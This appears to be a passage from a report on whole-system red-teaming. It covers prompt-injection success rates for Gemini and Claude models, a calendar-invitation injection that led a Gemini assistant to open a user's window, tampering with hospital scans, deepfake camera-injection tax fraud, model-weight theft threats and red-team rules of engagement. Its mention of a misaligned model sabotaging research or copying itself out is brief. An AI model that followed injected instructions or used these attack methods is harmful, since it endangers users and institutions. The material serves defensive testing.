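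By autumn 2026, attacks from that competition worked less than 1 per cent of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then replaced the human attackers with 16 AI agents that shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts per scenario. The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood them in 66 of 100 scenarios, or 87 counting only the first 150 attempts. Weaker Gemini models used as attackers all failed against it within 150 attempts.

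The attackers also benefited from experience. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest attacker failed within 150 attempts in 35 per cent of scenarios when it started with no stored strategies. When it could save successful strategies and reuse them in later scenarios, it failed in only 5 per cent. A company that assumes every attacker starts from scratch will therefore underestimate one who has practised elsewhere.

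These figures are for models tested without the product's other defences. The attackers aimed for harmless but irrelevant actions, which a model has less reason to refuse. In a smaller test of Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's additional defences switched on, a weaker attacker succeeded within 25 attempts in 6 of 80 scenarios. The two tests differ in too many ways to show how much the defences contributed.

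Anthropic published a more direct comparison in July 2026, using its own models. Its probes check incoming material for injected instructions, and its "auto mode" adds a second program that can block dangerous tool calls. The models used extended reasoning, and the table shows the number of scenarios in which at least one attack worked.

| Setting | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
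| Coding, probes | Opus 4.8 | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| | Opus 5 | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer, probes | Opus 4.8 | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| | Opus 5 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Web browsing, auto mode | Opus 4.8 | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| | Opus 5 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The browsing result is impressive. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports it, but also notes that OpenAI said in December that the problem may never be fully solved. No attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios, but the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be about 2 per cent. The attackers made only ten attempts per scenario, and it is unclear whether they had a chance to adapt to auto mode in particular. The probes alone gave Opus 4.8 much less protection.

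In the coding test, 0.56 per cent of attempts on the unprotected Opus 5 succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would have broken about 27 of the 40 scenarios. They broke 13, so the successes came disproportionately from a few weak scenarios. A company should therefore test its own application, because its rate may be far above or below the average.

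None of these tests measures how easily a stranger can get a false booking at the office. He can write that he is a maintenance engineer and will arrive at ten. An assistant that resists every prompt injection might still book him, because it is designed to book people who write in.

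## Cases that cross from one surface to another

Four documented cases can show how attacks on real systems move between surfaces, which the invented office entrance can't. They are different kinds of evidence: an authorised break-in at a hospital, a tax fraud in China, a research attack on a home assistant, and an expert study of how somebody might steal an AI company's models.

### A hospital's scans

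Someone who alters a medical scan before the radiologist sees it can change the patient's treatment. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) suggest motives ranging from insurance fraud to forcing a political candidate out of a race with a false cancer diagnosis. They tested separately whether an attacker could access a hospital's scans and whether altered scans would deceive radiologists.

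The testers had the hospital's permission but no key to the radiology department. They waited at night until cleaners opened the doors, then walked in and connected a small device between the CT scanner's workstation and the network leading to the image archive. This took 30 seconds, and they could then control the device wirelessly from the waiting room. The path crossed from people to the building when the cleaners opened the doors, and from the building to software when the device began to receive scans. In a real attack, it would cross back to people when a radiologist read an altered scan.

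Encryption should have made the device useless, but the scanner sent each scan twice in readable form, once unencrypted to a web viewer and once to the archive over a connection that used an encryption protocol but left the scan readable. The hospital might well have told an auditor that it encrypted its link to the archive. Within ten minutes, the testers also had the passwords of more than 27 staff. The archive's software supplier, which had over 2,000 installations, said its hospitals didn't enable encryption on these networks because "it is not common practice".

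The scan the testers intercepted was of a medical dummy. To test how altered scans were read, Mirsky and colleagues took real lung scans from a public collection and used neural networks to add or remove signs of cancer. Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, read 80 scans without knowing that 60 of them were altered. An AI detector that had won a million-dollar competition assessed the same scans.

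| Scans | Wrong diagnoses, three radiologists | Wrong diagnoses, AI detector |
|---|---|---|
| 30 with cancer added | 89 of 90 | 30 of 30 |
| 30 with cancer removed | 81 of 90 | 26 of 30 |
| 10 genuine, with cancer | 1 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| 10 genuine, healthy | 0 of 30 | 0 of 10 |

These counts come from the paper's detailed results. Its introduction gives a higher figure for removals, 94 per cent, probably because it counts individual growths instead of patients. The paper also says the AI was completely fooled, but the AI still found cancer in four of the 30 patients whose tumours the attack was meant to hide.

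The radiologists then learned about the attack and read 20 more scans, looking for tampering. They still misdiagnosed 60 per cent of the patients with added cancer and 87 per cent of those with cancer removed, according to the paper's introduction, or 70 and 90 per cent in its results section. Either way, the warning helped mainly against additions, presumably because a removed tumour leaves nothing to re-examine. There were only five scans of each altered kind, so the exact percentages matter little. The radiologists also suspected tampering in genuine scans, and Mirsky and colleagues think someone who is often wrong about tampering might stop reporting it.

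A cruder attack, in which software pasted real tumours into ten scans, worked badly. One of the radiologists recognised all ten as fakes, though he also rejected three of ten genuine scans. The attack path therefore depended much more on the attacker's AI than on any weakness in the hospital's AI. The hospital's detector would not have helped as a second opinion, because it reads the same altered file as the radiologist. When the two agree, automation bias could make a false result harder to doubt.

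Properly configured encryption would have been the cheapest way to block this attack path, at least where the equipment supports it. A digital signature protects more, because the scanner adds a code to each file that the radiologist's viewer uses to check that nobody has changed the file since. This works whether the attacker came in behind the cleaners or through one of the 1,849 medical image servers that Mirsky and colleagues found exposed to the internet. It doesn't work if the attacker controls the scanner's workstation or the viewer. The standard file format already allowed signatures in 2019, but Mirsky and colleagues had never seen an image archive use them.

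Since March 2023, US law has required companies seeking approval for new internet-capable medical devices to have a plan for handling security flaws and to list the software the devices contain. The law does little for a scanner that a hospital bought in 2015, and it doesn't require hospitals to verify signatures. A hospital can check for the 2019 problem fairly easily by recording some traffic between a scanner and the archive and seeing whether the images are readable.

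### A face check at the tax office

*Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, an entry in AVID's public database of AI failures, describes two people in China who wanted to issue false invoices through a local government tax system. They began in 2018, apparently as outsiders. The system, which AVID places in Shanghai, used face recognition to verify its users. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue records the same case under the same title and sets out the attack in steps.

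The fraud needed four things, each of which got past a different safeguard.

| Part | What it supplied | What it defeated |
|---|---|---|
| Bought personal data | A real person's identity and photograph | The comparison with official records |
| Altered phone | A prepared video in place of the camera's picture | The assumption that the picture came from the phone's camera |
| Synthetic video | A face that moved | The liveness check, which looks for signs of a living person |
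| Shell company | An apparent business with clients | Trust in invoices from a registered company |

The attack path started with people whose personal data had leaked, then crossed to a physical device, the fraudsters' own phone. It crossed into the tax office's software when the phone sent the video, and back to people when the supposed clients received official invoices. The liveness check should have stopped the attack, but it could only examine the video it received and could not reliably detect whether a camera had just recorded that video.

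AVID classifies the case as an adversarial example. This seems misleading, because the video showed the face of the person whose identity the fraudsters were using, and the model's match was probably correct. The case is closer to that of the accomplice at the office who adds his friend's photograph to the staff database.

The fraudsters collected 77 million dollars, according to AVID. That may be the face value of the invoices, in which case they kept much less. Black Hat's *The Living Dead Hacking Mobile Face Recognition SDK* (2023), slides from a security conference, mentions a prosecution in 2020, as well as two young men who got past a local bank's face recognition in 2019 and opened 76 false accounts.

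The same slides give black-market prices: 5 dollars for one person's identity photographs, 250 for an altered phone, and 300 for video software with lessons. The first false identity therefore costs 555 dollars, but the phone and software can be reused, so a hundred cost 1,050, or about 10.50 each. If better phone security made the altered phone ten times as expensive, the first identity would still cost only 2,805 dollars, which would hardly discourage someone who expects to make millions.

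The tax office could probably have broken the attack path most cheaply at the shell company. A low limit on invoices from new companies, raised once someone had confirmed that the business existed, would have cut the loss however good the video was. It would also have inconvenienced honest new companies that needed to send a large invoice in their first month.

Testers have since exploited the same camera weakness that the fraud relied on. Mitchell (2025), in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*, reports on a newer ATLAS case in which the red team of iProov, a biometrics company, passed a mobile identity check with a face-swap tool. SecurityBrief US adds that such tools can now reproduce the movements that liveness checks ask for, and that replacing the camera's picture removes some protections that depend on trusting the phone. iProov sells identity checks and ran the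 attack in a test environment, so the case shows only that the attack still worked on at least one system. The ATLAS record, *Live Deepfake Image Injection to Evade Mobile KYC Verification*, describes the financial harm as something the testers could have caused.

### A calendar invitation and a window

Google's Gemini assistants can read a user's calendar and, if the user allows it, operate lights, boilers and windows at home. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested what a stranger could make these assistants do, attacking only their own accounts. They assumed an attacker who knows the victim's email address and can send an invitation or an email, but has no special equipment or expertise in attacking AI. Some users' settings keep invitations from unknown senders off the calendar, but those settings wouldn't stop a former partner or a colleague.

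The invitation contained a prompt injection, which first crossed a trust boundary when the invitation appeared in the user's calendar. The assistant read the injection when the user asked about upcoming events. The attack path crossed from software to the physical surface when the assistant opened a window in the user's flat. In other trials, the assistant switched on a boiler, streamed video of the user or disclosed the titles of his meetings.

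Google had a safeguard against this. The agent that read the calendar couldn't start the agent that controlled the home; only a central model could. But the central model read the calendar agent's output, so the stranger's instruction reached it anyway. The assistant then acted after the user's next polite reply, as though the user had asked it to.

Nassi and colleagues rated 14 threats with a method adapted from a standard for cybersecurity in cars. They scored the impact of each on finances, daily life, safety and privacy, and kept only the highest of the four scores. For likelihood they averaged six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. They then looked up the two results in a matrix. Almost every attack got the same likelihood scores:

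| Factor | Attack as tested | With the proposed defences |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 | 1 |
| Expertise | 2 | 1 |
| Window of opportunity | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | 2 | 0 |
| Preparation time | 3 | 0 |
| User interaction | 2 | 2 |
| **Average** | **2.5 (very likely)** | **1.17 (unlikely)** |

Nassi and colleagues rated opening a window as critical, because it is very easy to do and could expose a person's home to burglars or photographers. They rated the boiler threat as high. They report that 73 per cent of the threats are high or worse, although their own list has 10 out of 14, which is 71 per cent. Not all 14 were new demonstrations. They took the disinformation threat from earlier work, and inferred from their theft of email data that a self-spreading attack would be possible.

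Averaging these factors is questionable because an attacker needs all of them, like the steps under an AND node in an attack tree. Suppose an attack requires secret knowledge of how Google built the assistant, which scores 0, but is otherwise as easy as possible. Its average is 2.5, the same as that of an attack that needs only an email address. The rating also does not include how often an injected instruction works.

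Nassi and colleagues estimate, without a new test, that their proposed defences lower every threat to medium or below. This result is sensitive to small changes in the scores. If an attacker could prepare in three weeks instead of several months, one score would rise from 0 to 1 and the average to 1.33, above the 1.2 boundary between "unlikely" and "moderately likely". Opening the window would then be a high risk again. AI agents can now search for working injections automatically, so preparation may take less than several months.

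Google learned of the attacks in February 2025 and asked for 90 days to deal with them. In its published response, Google called the scenarios theoretical, although the researchers had supplied videos, but said it had given the problem high priority. The company introduced confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and better detection of injected instructions. It reports good results from rerunning the original attacks and many variations, but these were internal tests and the response includes no success rates.

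Requiring confirmation is probably the easiest way to break this attack path. If the home-control software asks the user to confirm before opening a window whenever the assistant has just read outside content, a user who has only said "thank you" will notice that something is wrong. The extra step would bother few users, since most rarely open windows through a chatbot.

### A company's model weights

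A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it and without the developer's monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes how an attacker might copy them. The report is a threat model, not an account of a theft, although RAND found evidence that attackers had used most of the methods against other targets.

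The attackers' starting access and resources vary so much that RAND sorts them into five classes, from amateurs to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. It identifies 38 attack vectors in nine categories:

| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about |
| Misusing existing credentials | 4 | Social engineering |
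| Undermining access control | 4 | A hidden weakness in the login system |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | A less well-protected copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Reconstructing a model from its answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping |
| Physical access | 7 | Armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | A compromised supplier |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery |

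RAND used the opinions of 32 experts to score how feasible each vector is for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. Eight vectors got the lowest score for the three weaker classes but a higher score for at least one of the two state-level classes. A company that plans only for criminals could reasonably ignore those eight, but it would then be unprepared for an intelligence service.

RAND lists single steps but leaves open how an attacker would combine them. For example, an attacker might bribe an employee to place a device in an office, use the device to capture a colleague's password, and use the password to open a forgotten copy of the weights. This path crosses from people to the building and then to software. Human resources, the guards and the IT department could each stop it, but each would see only one step.

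A limit on how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored should block nearly all such paths. The largest models take up terabytes. A thief could copy two terabytes of weights in about 33 minutes at a gigabyte per second, but would need about 23 days at a megabyte per second. The slower connection could still carry well over 100,000 words of ordinary answers every second. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

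The limit protects only the copies of the weights behind it. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops, although this will probably become less common. The cheapest first measure is therefore to find all the copies and delete as many as possible. RAND likewise says that many other controls depend on first moving the weights to a few monitored systems.

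### Five levels of security

For each class of attacker, RAND defines a security level (SL) that should stop it. Every level includes the measures of the levels below.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Regular updates, a second proof of identity at login | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews | Not specified |
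| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted ways to use the weights, approval by several people | 2 |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing | 4 |
| SL5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone | 8 |

SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some believed SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Adding layers of defence also gives little protection if one administrator under financial pressure can switch off three of them.

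In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and published its first draft standard in March 2026. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to a billion dollars. They also count the AI as a possible insider, since a misaligned model might sabotage research or try to copy itself to outside systems, but the draft does not yet include measures specific to that threat.

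The draft puts the weights in enclaves, isolated areas inside a network with no outside connections, and physically limits how much data can leave each enclave. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted disks. This replaces a software attack path with a physical one, so the company has to protect whoever carries the disks. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. They note that makers of AI chips exclude physical attacks from their threat models, which fits Intel's and AMD's response to TEE.fail.

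Two RAND publications from August 2026 make the levels more concrete. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) specifies 262 controls for reaching that level, directed against 31 of the more feasible attack vectors, and estimates that a company could introduce them in six to twelve months. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that proven technology is now enough to build an SL5 data centre. Such a centre would only run finished models, with fixed software and very few connections, so this doesn't really contradict the 2024 verdict. A company that wants to train new models or serve millions of customers would still have no complete solution.

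Research ideas, like model weights, are worth stealing. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same approach to them and lists 44 attack vectors. An employee can give away an important idea in a short conversation, which limits on outgoing data would not prevent.

It is much harder to say what companies actually do because, according to the FAR.AI talk, they don't publish which level they have reached. RAND guesses that most leading developers might already follow many of the lower-level measures for protecting ideas, which is the easier part. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still counts protecting weights against the strongest attackers among the hardest problems in AI security. Another RAND study, of rules for the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries, concludes that standards need verification and enforcement to work, but a voluntary draft has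 neither.

### Who owned the crossing

In all four cases, the path passes from something that one party controls to something that another party controls.

| Case | Where ownership changes | Would testing the model alone find the path? |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | From those who control the doors to those who run the network, then to the radiologists | Partly. It could show that altered scans deceive the detector, but not that anybody can alter them |
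| Tax office | From the fraudsters' phone to the government's system | Only if the testers may replace the camera's picture |
| Home assistant | From a stranger's invitation to Google's assistant, then to the user's window | Mostly. It could show that the model obeys an invitation, but not what the assistant can operate |
| Model weights | From employees and suppliers to the developer | Hardly. At most 3 of the 38 vectors work through the model's own inputs and outputs |

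Model testing helps most against the home assistant attack, because that attack fails unless the model follows the stranger's instruction. In the hospital, even a perfect cancer detector wouldn't stop the attack, since it would correctly report what the altered scan showed. The 3 in the last row counts methods and doesn't measure risk. If reconstructing a model from its answers became easy, that one vector could matter more than the other 37.

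Only the tax fraud shows what real criminals chose. They replaced the picture instead of attacking the face matching, which supports the idea that attackers take the easiest route. The hospital test shows that a path existed but not that an attacker would prefer it, especially when other hospitals had image servers open to the internet. The home study shows how little an attacker needs, and RAND's list mostly shows what experts worry about.

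The cheapest fixes mostly come late in the attack path, on the surface the attack crosses into. The radiologist's viewer checks the scan's signature, the tax office limits a new company's invoices, the home system requests confirmation before opening a window, and the weight store restricts what data can leave. A late check covers many entry points, including ones the defender hasn't thought of, but it reveals little about how the attacker got in. A failed signature check would show the hospital that somebody had changed a scan, but the attacker's device would still be in the scanner room.

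## Running a whole-system test

The testers who followed the cleaners into the hospital had the hospital's permission. Much of the work in a whole-system test is getting the right permission and deciding how to use it. The company with the office entrance might run its own test as follows.

### From losses to retest

The company first chooses which losses and which attacker to test for. Suppose it picks the theft of files from the servers by a criminal with 10,000 to spend. The network path costs 40,000 a try, so the team can leave it for another test. The team also doesn't have to find out how easily a saboteur could stop the air conditioning.

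The company and the red team then write the rules of engagement, which set out what the team may do, to what, when, and how it stops. A short version might look like this:

| Question | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| Where? | The lobby, corridor, stairs and server room, but not the floor that another firm rents |
| When? | Weekdays from 7:00 to 20:00, for three weeks in March |
| Which methods? | False bookings, stories told to the guard, following staff through doors. No forced doors, no threats, no posing as police |
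| What counts as success? | A photograph of a marked card that the company has left in the server room |
| Who knows? | The security manager, the head of personnel and the landlord |
| Who can stop the test? | Any of those three, or any tester, by telephone at any hour |

The card spares the company from having a tester copy real files to prove a point.

Next, the team gathers information as the attacker would, by watching the entrance and finding out who works there. Then it tries the attack paths, starting with quiet attempts, such as emails to the booking assistant, and leaving the bold ones until last. This order helps because a guard who has caught one tester will be suspicious of everyone for days. The testers record the time of every action so that the defenders can later compare the log with what they noticed.

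A test should stop when the team reaches the goal, time runs out, somebody could get hurt or a real attack begins. The security manager needs to be able to find out within minutes whether the team caused an alarm, because a burglar who arrived during the test would benefit if everyone assumed he was a tester.

Restoring the system means returning badges, unplugging devices and removing false names from the visitor list. For an AI assistant, the team also has to delete the test emails and anything the assistant has stored from them, or it may act on them again weeks later. Someone other than the tester who made the changes should use the record to confirm that each one has been reversed.

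The team's report describes each path step by step, including failed attempts, which are needed to calculate a success rate. After the company has made its repairs, the team should repeat the path that worked and also try the one that is now the attacker's best option. In the earlier calculation, having the guard telephone the host made the disguise the best option, so a retest of false bookings alone would miss it.

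### Starting with a stolen badge

Red teams don't always perform every step of an attack path. The company may hand a tester a badge and say to assume it was stolen. Testers of European banks call this kind of help a leg-up.

Supplying testers with badges lets them skip the booking and the guard, which can save a great deal of time. With the invented figures for the booking path, a tester has a 0.5 chance of getting a false booking and a 0.7 chance of getting past the guard, so only 35 per cent of attempts reach the server-room door. The company would need about 29 attempts at the whole path to watch ten at that door, and the guard would recognise the testers long before the end. If the testers already had badges, the company would need only ten attempts.

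A granted step also makes up for the testers' limited time. A real attacker may be able to wait six months for the guard to go on holiday. A team that has three weeks and fails at the front desk would learn nothing about the rooms behind it unless it was let through.

The drawback of giving testers a badge is that the result applies only to someone who already has one. If testers get into the server room six times out of ten, the company may remember the 60 per cent and forget that the whole path works about 21 per cent of the time. Giving testers the badge also removes the defenders' chances to notice someone trying to get one. If the defenders have a 20 per cent chance of noticing the false booking and another 20 per cent chance at the desk, they would notice 36 per cent of real attackers before those attackers had a badge.

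The tester's starting access should also match what an attacker could have obtained. A stranger with a false booking gets a visitor's badge, so a tester who starts with an employee's badge is testing a different attack path.

A team can also grant a step that involves an AI model. For example, it can assume that the booking assistant follows a stranger's instructions and test whether the other software limits the damage. The team then doesn't have to find a message that makes the assistant comply, and the result remains useful after the company switches to a new model. But the test doesn't measure how often the assistant would follow such instructions.

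### Two arrests in Iowa

Testers do things that would be crimes without permission from someone entitled to give it. A case from Iowa shows how permission can be a problem even with a signed contract.

In 2019 the Iowa Judicial Branch hired the security company Coalfire. Associated Press (2019) reported that the $75,000 contract described a physical penetration test and named the Polk County and Dallas County courthouses and the Judicial Branch Building. Two Coalfire employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, got into the Judicial Branch Building and left a business card. On the morning of 10 September, a court employee congratulated them, according to the *Statement of Facts* (2026) from their later lawsuit.

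Shortly after midnight on 11 September, De Mercurio and Wynn entered the Dallas County Courthouse. According to *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), they found a door unlocked, closed it and got past it to document its weaknesses. An alarm eventually went off, and they waited for somebody to respond. Six officers checked their identities and authorisation and told them they were free to go, but the sheriff, Chad Leonard, then arrived and sent them to jail.

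They faced charges of burglary, which alone carried up to five years in prison, and possession of burglary tools. The county reduced the charges to trespassing in October, according to Business Record's *Dallas County drops charges against pentesting employees testing courthouse security*, and later dropped them.

The trouble was that the courts use the courthouse but don't control it. The building also houses county offices, and the sheriff is responsible for its security. The Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019) records that nobody had told the county about the test. In 2015 the Judicial Branch had told Coalfire that it didn't control the courthouses, but it may not have repeated this in 2019. Coalfire drafted the new contract from the old documents, and no lawyer at the Judicial Branch reviewed it.

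The two sides also understood the contract differently. It permitted lockpicking, but court officials had expected this only at doors to their own secure areas. It required their approval for tests outside 6:00 to 18:00, and they knew of no request for approval. But De Mercurio and Wynn say the client specifically asked them to concentrate on covert entry after hours.

An outside law firm found an ambiguous contract and poor supervision, but no deception or ill intent on either side. The Associated Press (2019), reporting on the firm's investigation, said the greatest problem was the failure to consider the counties. The firm also thought it unclear whether the courts' authority extended beyond the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers, which testers can't be expected to settle during a test.

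Somebody at the Judicial Branch knew on 10 September that the testers had entered its building, but at the Senate hearing on 4 October, court officials said that the branch had only recently discovered the after-hours entry. A congratulatory email from the testers' contact is therefore poor evidence that the organisation has approved what they are doing.

### How the case ended

On 21 January 2026, Dallas County and Leonard agreed to pay the two men 600,000 dollars, according to their lawyer, Diaz (2026), in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*. De Mercurio and Wynn write that the settlement confirms their work was authorised. It helps their reputations, but a settlement doesn't decide a legal question. Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) reports that Leonard claimed only he could authorise such work, and insisted the test was illegal even after the charges were dropped.

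The Judicial Branch wasn't a party to the settlement. Diaz says state law gives it immunity, so it avoided a lawsuit even though its contract caused much of the confusion. Its testers spent more than six years clearing their names. Testers should therefore check carefully what a client has the authority to permit.

Whether the sheriff should have known everything in advance is debatable. Diaz explains that the testers were supposed to keep the exercise secret from law enforcement so that the assessment would be valid. But an officer who answers an alarm at night may be armed and will assume the tester is a burglar. One solution is to tell only one senior person in each organisation that could respond. In Dallas County that person would probably have been Leonard, and his deputies could still have answered the alarm without knowing about the test.

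In October 2019 Iowa's chief justice ordered court administrators to consult local officials and have a lawyer review every contract. These rules address what went wrong. The same order banned physical break-ins at courthouses and any entry by testers outside business hours, which seems excessive. De Mercurio and Wynn, who now work for a security company and so have an interest in the matter, object that such restrictions create blind spots. They have a point, since a test during business hours wouldn't have found a door unlocked at midnight.

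### Duties on both sides

The paperwork in Iowa was not especially thin. The documents that the courts released, listed in Security Boulevard's *The Beans Shall We Say Have Been Spilt* (2019), include rules of engagement and a separate authorisation for social engineering. A contract can divide up the duties of host and red team along these lines:

| Matter | The host | The red team |
|---|---|---|
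| Scope | Lists places, systems, methods and hours, and names what is excluded | Asks before doing anything that isn't on the list |
| Legal protection | Gets written consent from every owner and has a lawyer check it | Carries the consent and refuses to start without it |
| Contact | Keeps someone with authority available throughout | Reports accidents and real intrusions immediately |
| Evidence | Supplies marked objects or dummy files | Collects as little as possible, stores it securely and deletes it on an agreed date |
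| Disclosure | Tells other owners and suppliers about flaws that affect them | Reports dangerous flaws at once instead of saving them for the final report |

At the office, the owners include the landlord, the company that employs the guard and the supplier of the booking assistant. If the assistant runs on the supplier's computers, the office company can't give permission to attack them. It may have to ask the supplier for a separate copy of the assistant to test, which is safer but might have different settings from the real one.

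Disclosing a flaw can be awkward. Suppose the testers discover that the gate opens for anyone when its software restarts. The manufacturer's other customers have the same problem, but the office company would prefer that nobody knew about it. The contract should state who tells the manufacturer and how long it has to fix the flaw before anyone publishes it.

### Deceiving staff

An employer can permit a test of its own doors, but it can't really consent on a guard's behalf to a tester lying to him. If the employer asks him first, it can no longer test how he reacts to a stranger.

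A reasonable compromise is to tell all staff that such tests take place and roughly what they involve, without giving dates. This shouldn't make the results much less realistic, because even a specific warning had stopped working after two weeks in the telephone experiment at Twente. Staff representatives can also review the planned stories in confidence. The team should deceive as few people as the question requires. The environment-focused method from Twente helps with this because the person responsible for the target knows about the test.

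Some stories are too cruel to use in a test, such as a false message about redundancies or a sick child. Such a message might work very well and a criminal would send it, so leaving it out makes the test less realistic. But the company already knows from the hospital phishing study that a well-chosen subject can fool almost a third of recipients, so it would learn little by distressing staff.

Privacy is a problem because testers see more than they are looking for. A hidden camera also films visitors, and the assistant's mailbox contains messages from people who never agreed to the test. To call the helpdesk with a cloned voice, the team needs permission from the person whose voice it copies. Cleaners and guards often work for another company, so that company has to agree to the test too.

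The tester should debrief the guard soon after the test, in private, and before other staff hear about it. The tester explains what happened and why the cover story worked, then listens, because the guard may know something that isn't in any procedure, for example that hosts rarely answer their phones before ten.

The test report shouldn't name the people who were deceived. If only one guard works at the desk, even "the guard" identifies him, so the company should agree in writing before the test not to discipline anyone over the results. Dismissing one unlucky person would leave the procedure just as weak and teach everyone else to hide their mistakes, which delays the response to a real attack. The agreement can make an exception for deliberate misconduct, such as selling a badge.

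### Banks in Europe

European finance has the most developed rules for tests of this kind. The European Central Bank published TIBER-EU, a common framework for intelligence-led red-team tests, in 2018. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial companies selected by the authorities to run similar tests, normally at least every three years.

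Five parties take part in the test. A small control team inside the bank knows about it and manages its risks, but the defenders don't know. An outside company studies which attackers are likely to target the bank and suggests scenarios. The red team carries out the scenarios, and a public authority supervises the process.

The test must cover critical functions, and it runs on the live systems that the bank's customers use. Testing live systems avoids relying on a copy whose settings may differ, but a mistake could interrupt real payments, which is one reason for having the control team. After a preparation period, active testing lasts at least twelve weeks. The attackers and defenders then review the attacks together.

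DORA also deals with ownership better than the Iowa contract did. When a test covers supplier systems that run a bank's critical function, the bank has to make sure the supplier takes part. The authority confirms at the end that the test met the requirements, so that authorities in other EU countries can accept it.

TIBER-EU tests cover people and procedures as well as technology, and they ordinarily include deceptive emails. Testers can also attempt physical entry if a scenario calls for it. However, DORA defines the test as using real attackers' methods on critical live systems, with no general requirement to attempt physical entry, so a bank could complete the test without learning whether a stranger can walk into its server room.

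### SABER

SABER, a programme run by the US military's research agency, DARPA, is meant to build a red team that can test how well attacks on AI work in the field. Its announcement, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), argues that researchers have mostly demonstrated these attacks in controlled settings, with full access to the model and complete control of its input. Nobody therefore knows how well they work in field conditions, where glare, weather and a moving camera can disrupt a printed pattern.

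The team combines physical changes to the surroundings, attacks designed against AI, computer intrusion, and electronic warfare, such as interfering with sensors. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, the programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, says that risk assessment of such systems has been "overly focused on the model". He wants assessments to cover the environment, sensors, data links and the process that produces the model as well.

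In the first exercise, the red team tries to slow down a ground vehicle that drives itself across country. In the second, the team tries to make the missions of a drone with rotors fail. Each exercise lasts nine months, with experiments in months one, three, six and nine. The first experiment uses only existing techniques, to provide a baseline. Each event lasts at least seven days, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025).

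The announcement says that the team will receive no passwords, back doors or model weights in advance. The later answers describe trials with four levels of access, from white-box, in which attackers can normally see inside the model, to "hidden-box". The two documents are hard to reconcile completely, but varying the access is a good idea. The team can compare how much damage it does with and without inside knowledge, and so measure how much being given that knowledge helps an attack.

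SABER covers only attacks that work through an AI component. Attackers may break into the vehicle's computers to change what the model perceives, but they may not tamper directly with the steering. SABER also excludes attacks on the defenders' command systems, and its four kinds of technique don't include deceiving the operators. These limits suit a programme that wants to learn about AI, but a real enemy would take whichever route was easiest, so a vehicle that does well in SABER could still be easy to stop.

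Bastian (2025), in slides with the same title as the announcement, gives a formula for the red team's effectiveness:

R = 1 / (aP + bT + cC)

Here P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack, T and C are the time and cost of the attack on a standard scale, and the weights a, b and c add up to one. The target is a 40 per cent increase in R by the last experiment of each exercise.

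The team could reach that target without doing any more damage. Suppose the weights are equal and the first attack reduces the vehicle to 80 per cent of its normal speed, with T and C both at 1. R is then about 1.07. If the team later causes the same slowdown with T at 0.5 and C at 0.7, R is 1.5, which is 40 per cent higher. Cheaper attacks matter because more enemies can afford them, but readers will need the separate figures for speed, T and C. The slides also propose 1/R as a proxy for security risk, which seems backwards, because 1/R falls as the attacks improve.

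DARPA planned to start in early November 2025 and finish 24 months later. Under that plan, the ground-vehicle exercise would run through most of 2026, and the drone exercise would follow. The schedule may have slipped, since contracts were still being announced in 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February, and in May Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests.

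No SABER results appear to be public yet. The exercises require a security clearance, and DARPA has to approve every publication, so outsiders may only ever see a summary. SABER also leaves out language models, so the office company wouldn't learn much about its booking assistant even from full results.

| | TIBER-EU and DORA | SABER |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Live systems of banks and other financial companies | Existing self-driving ground vehicles and drones |
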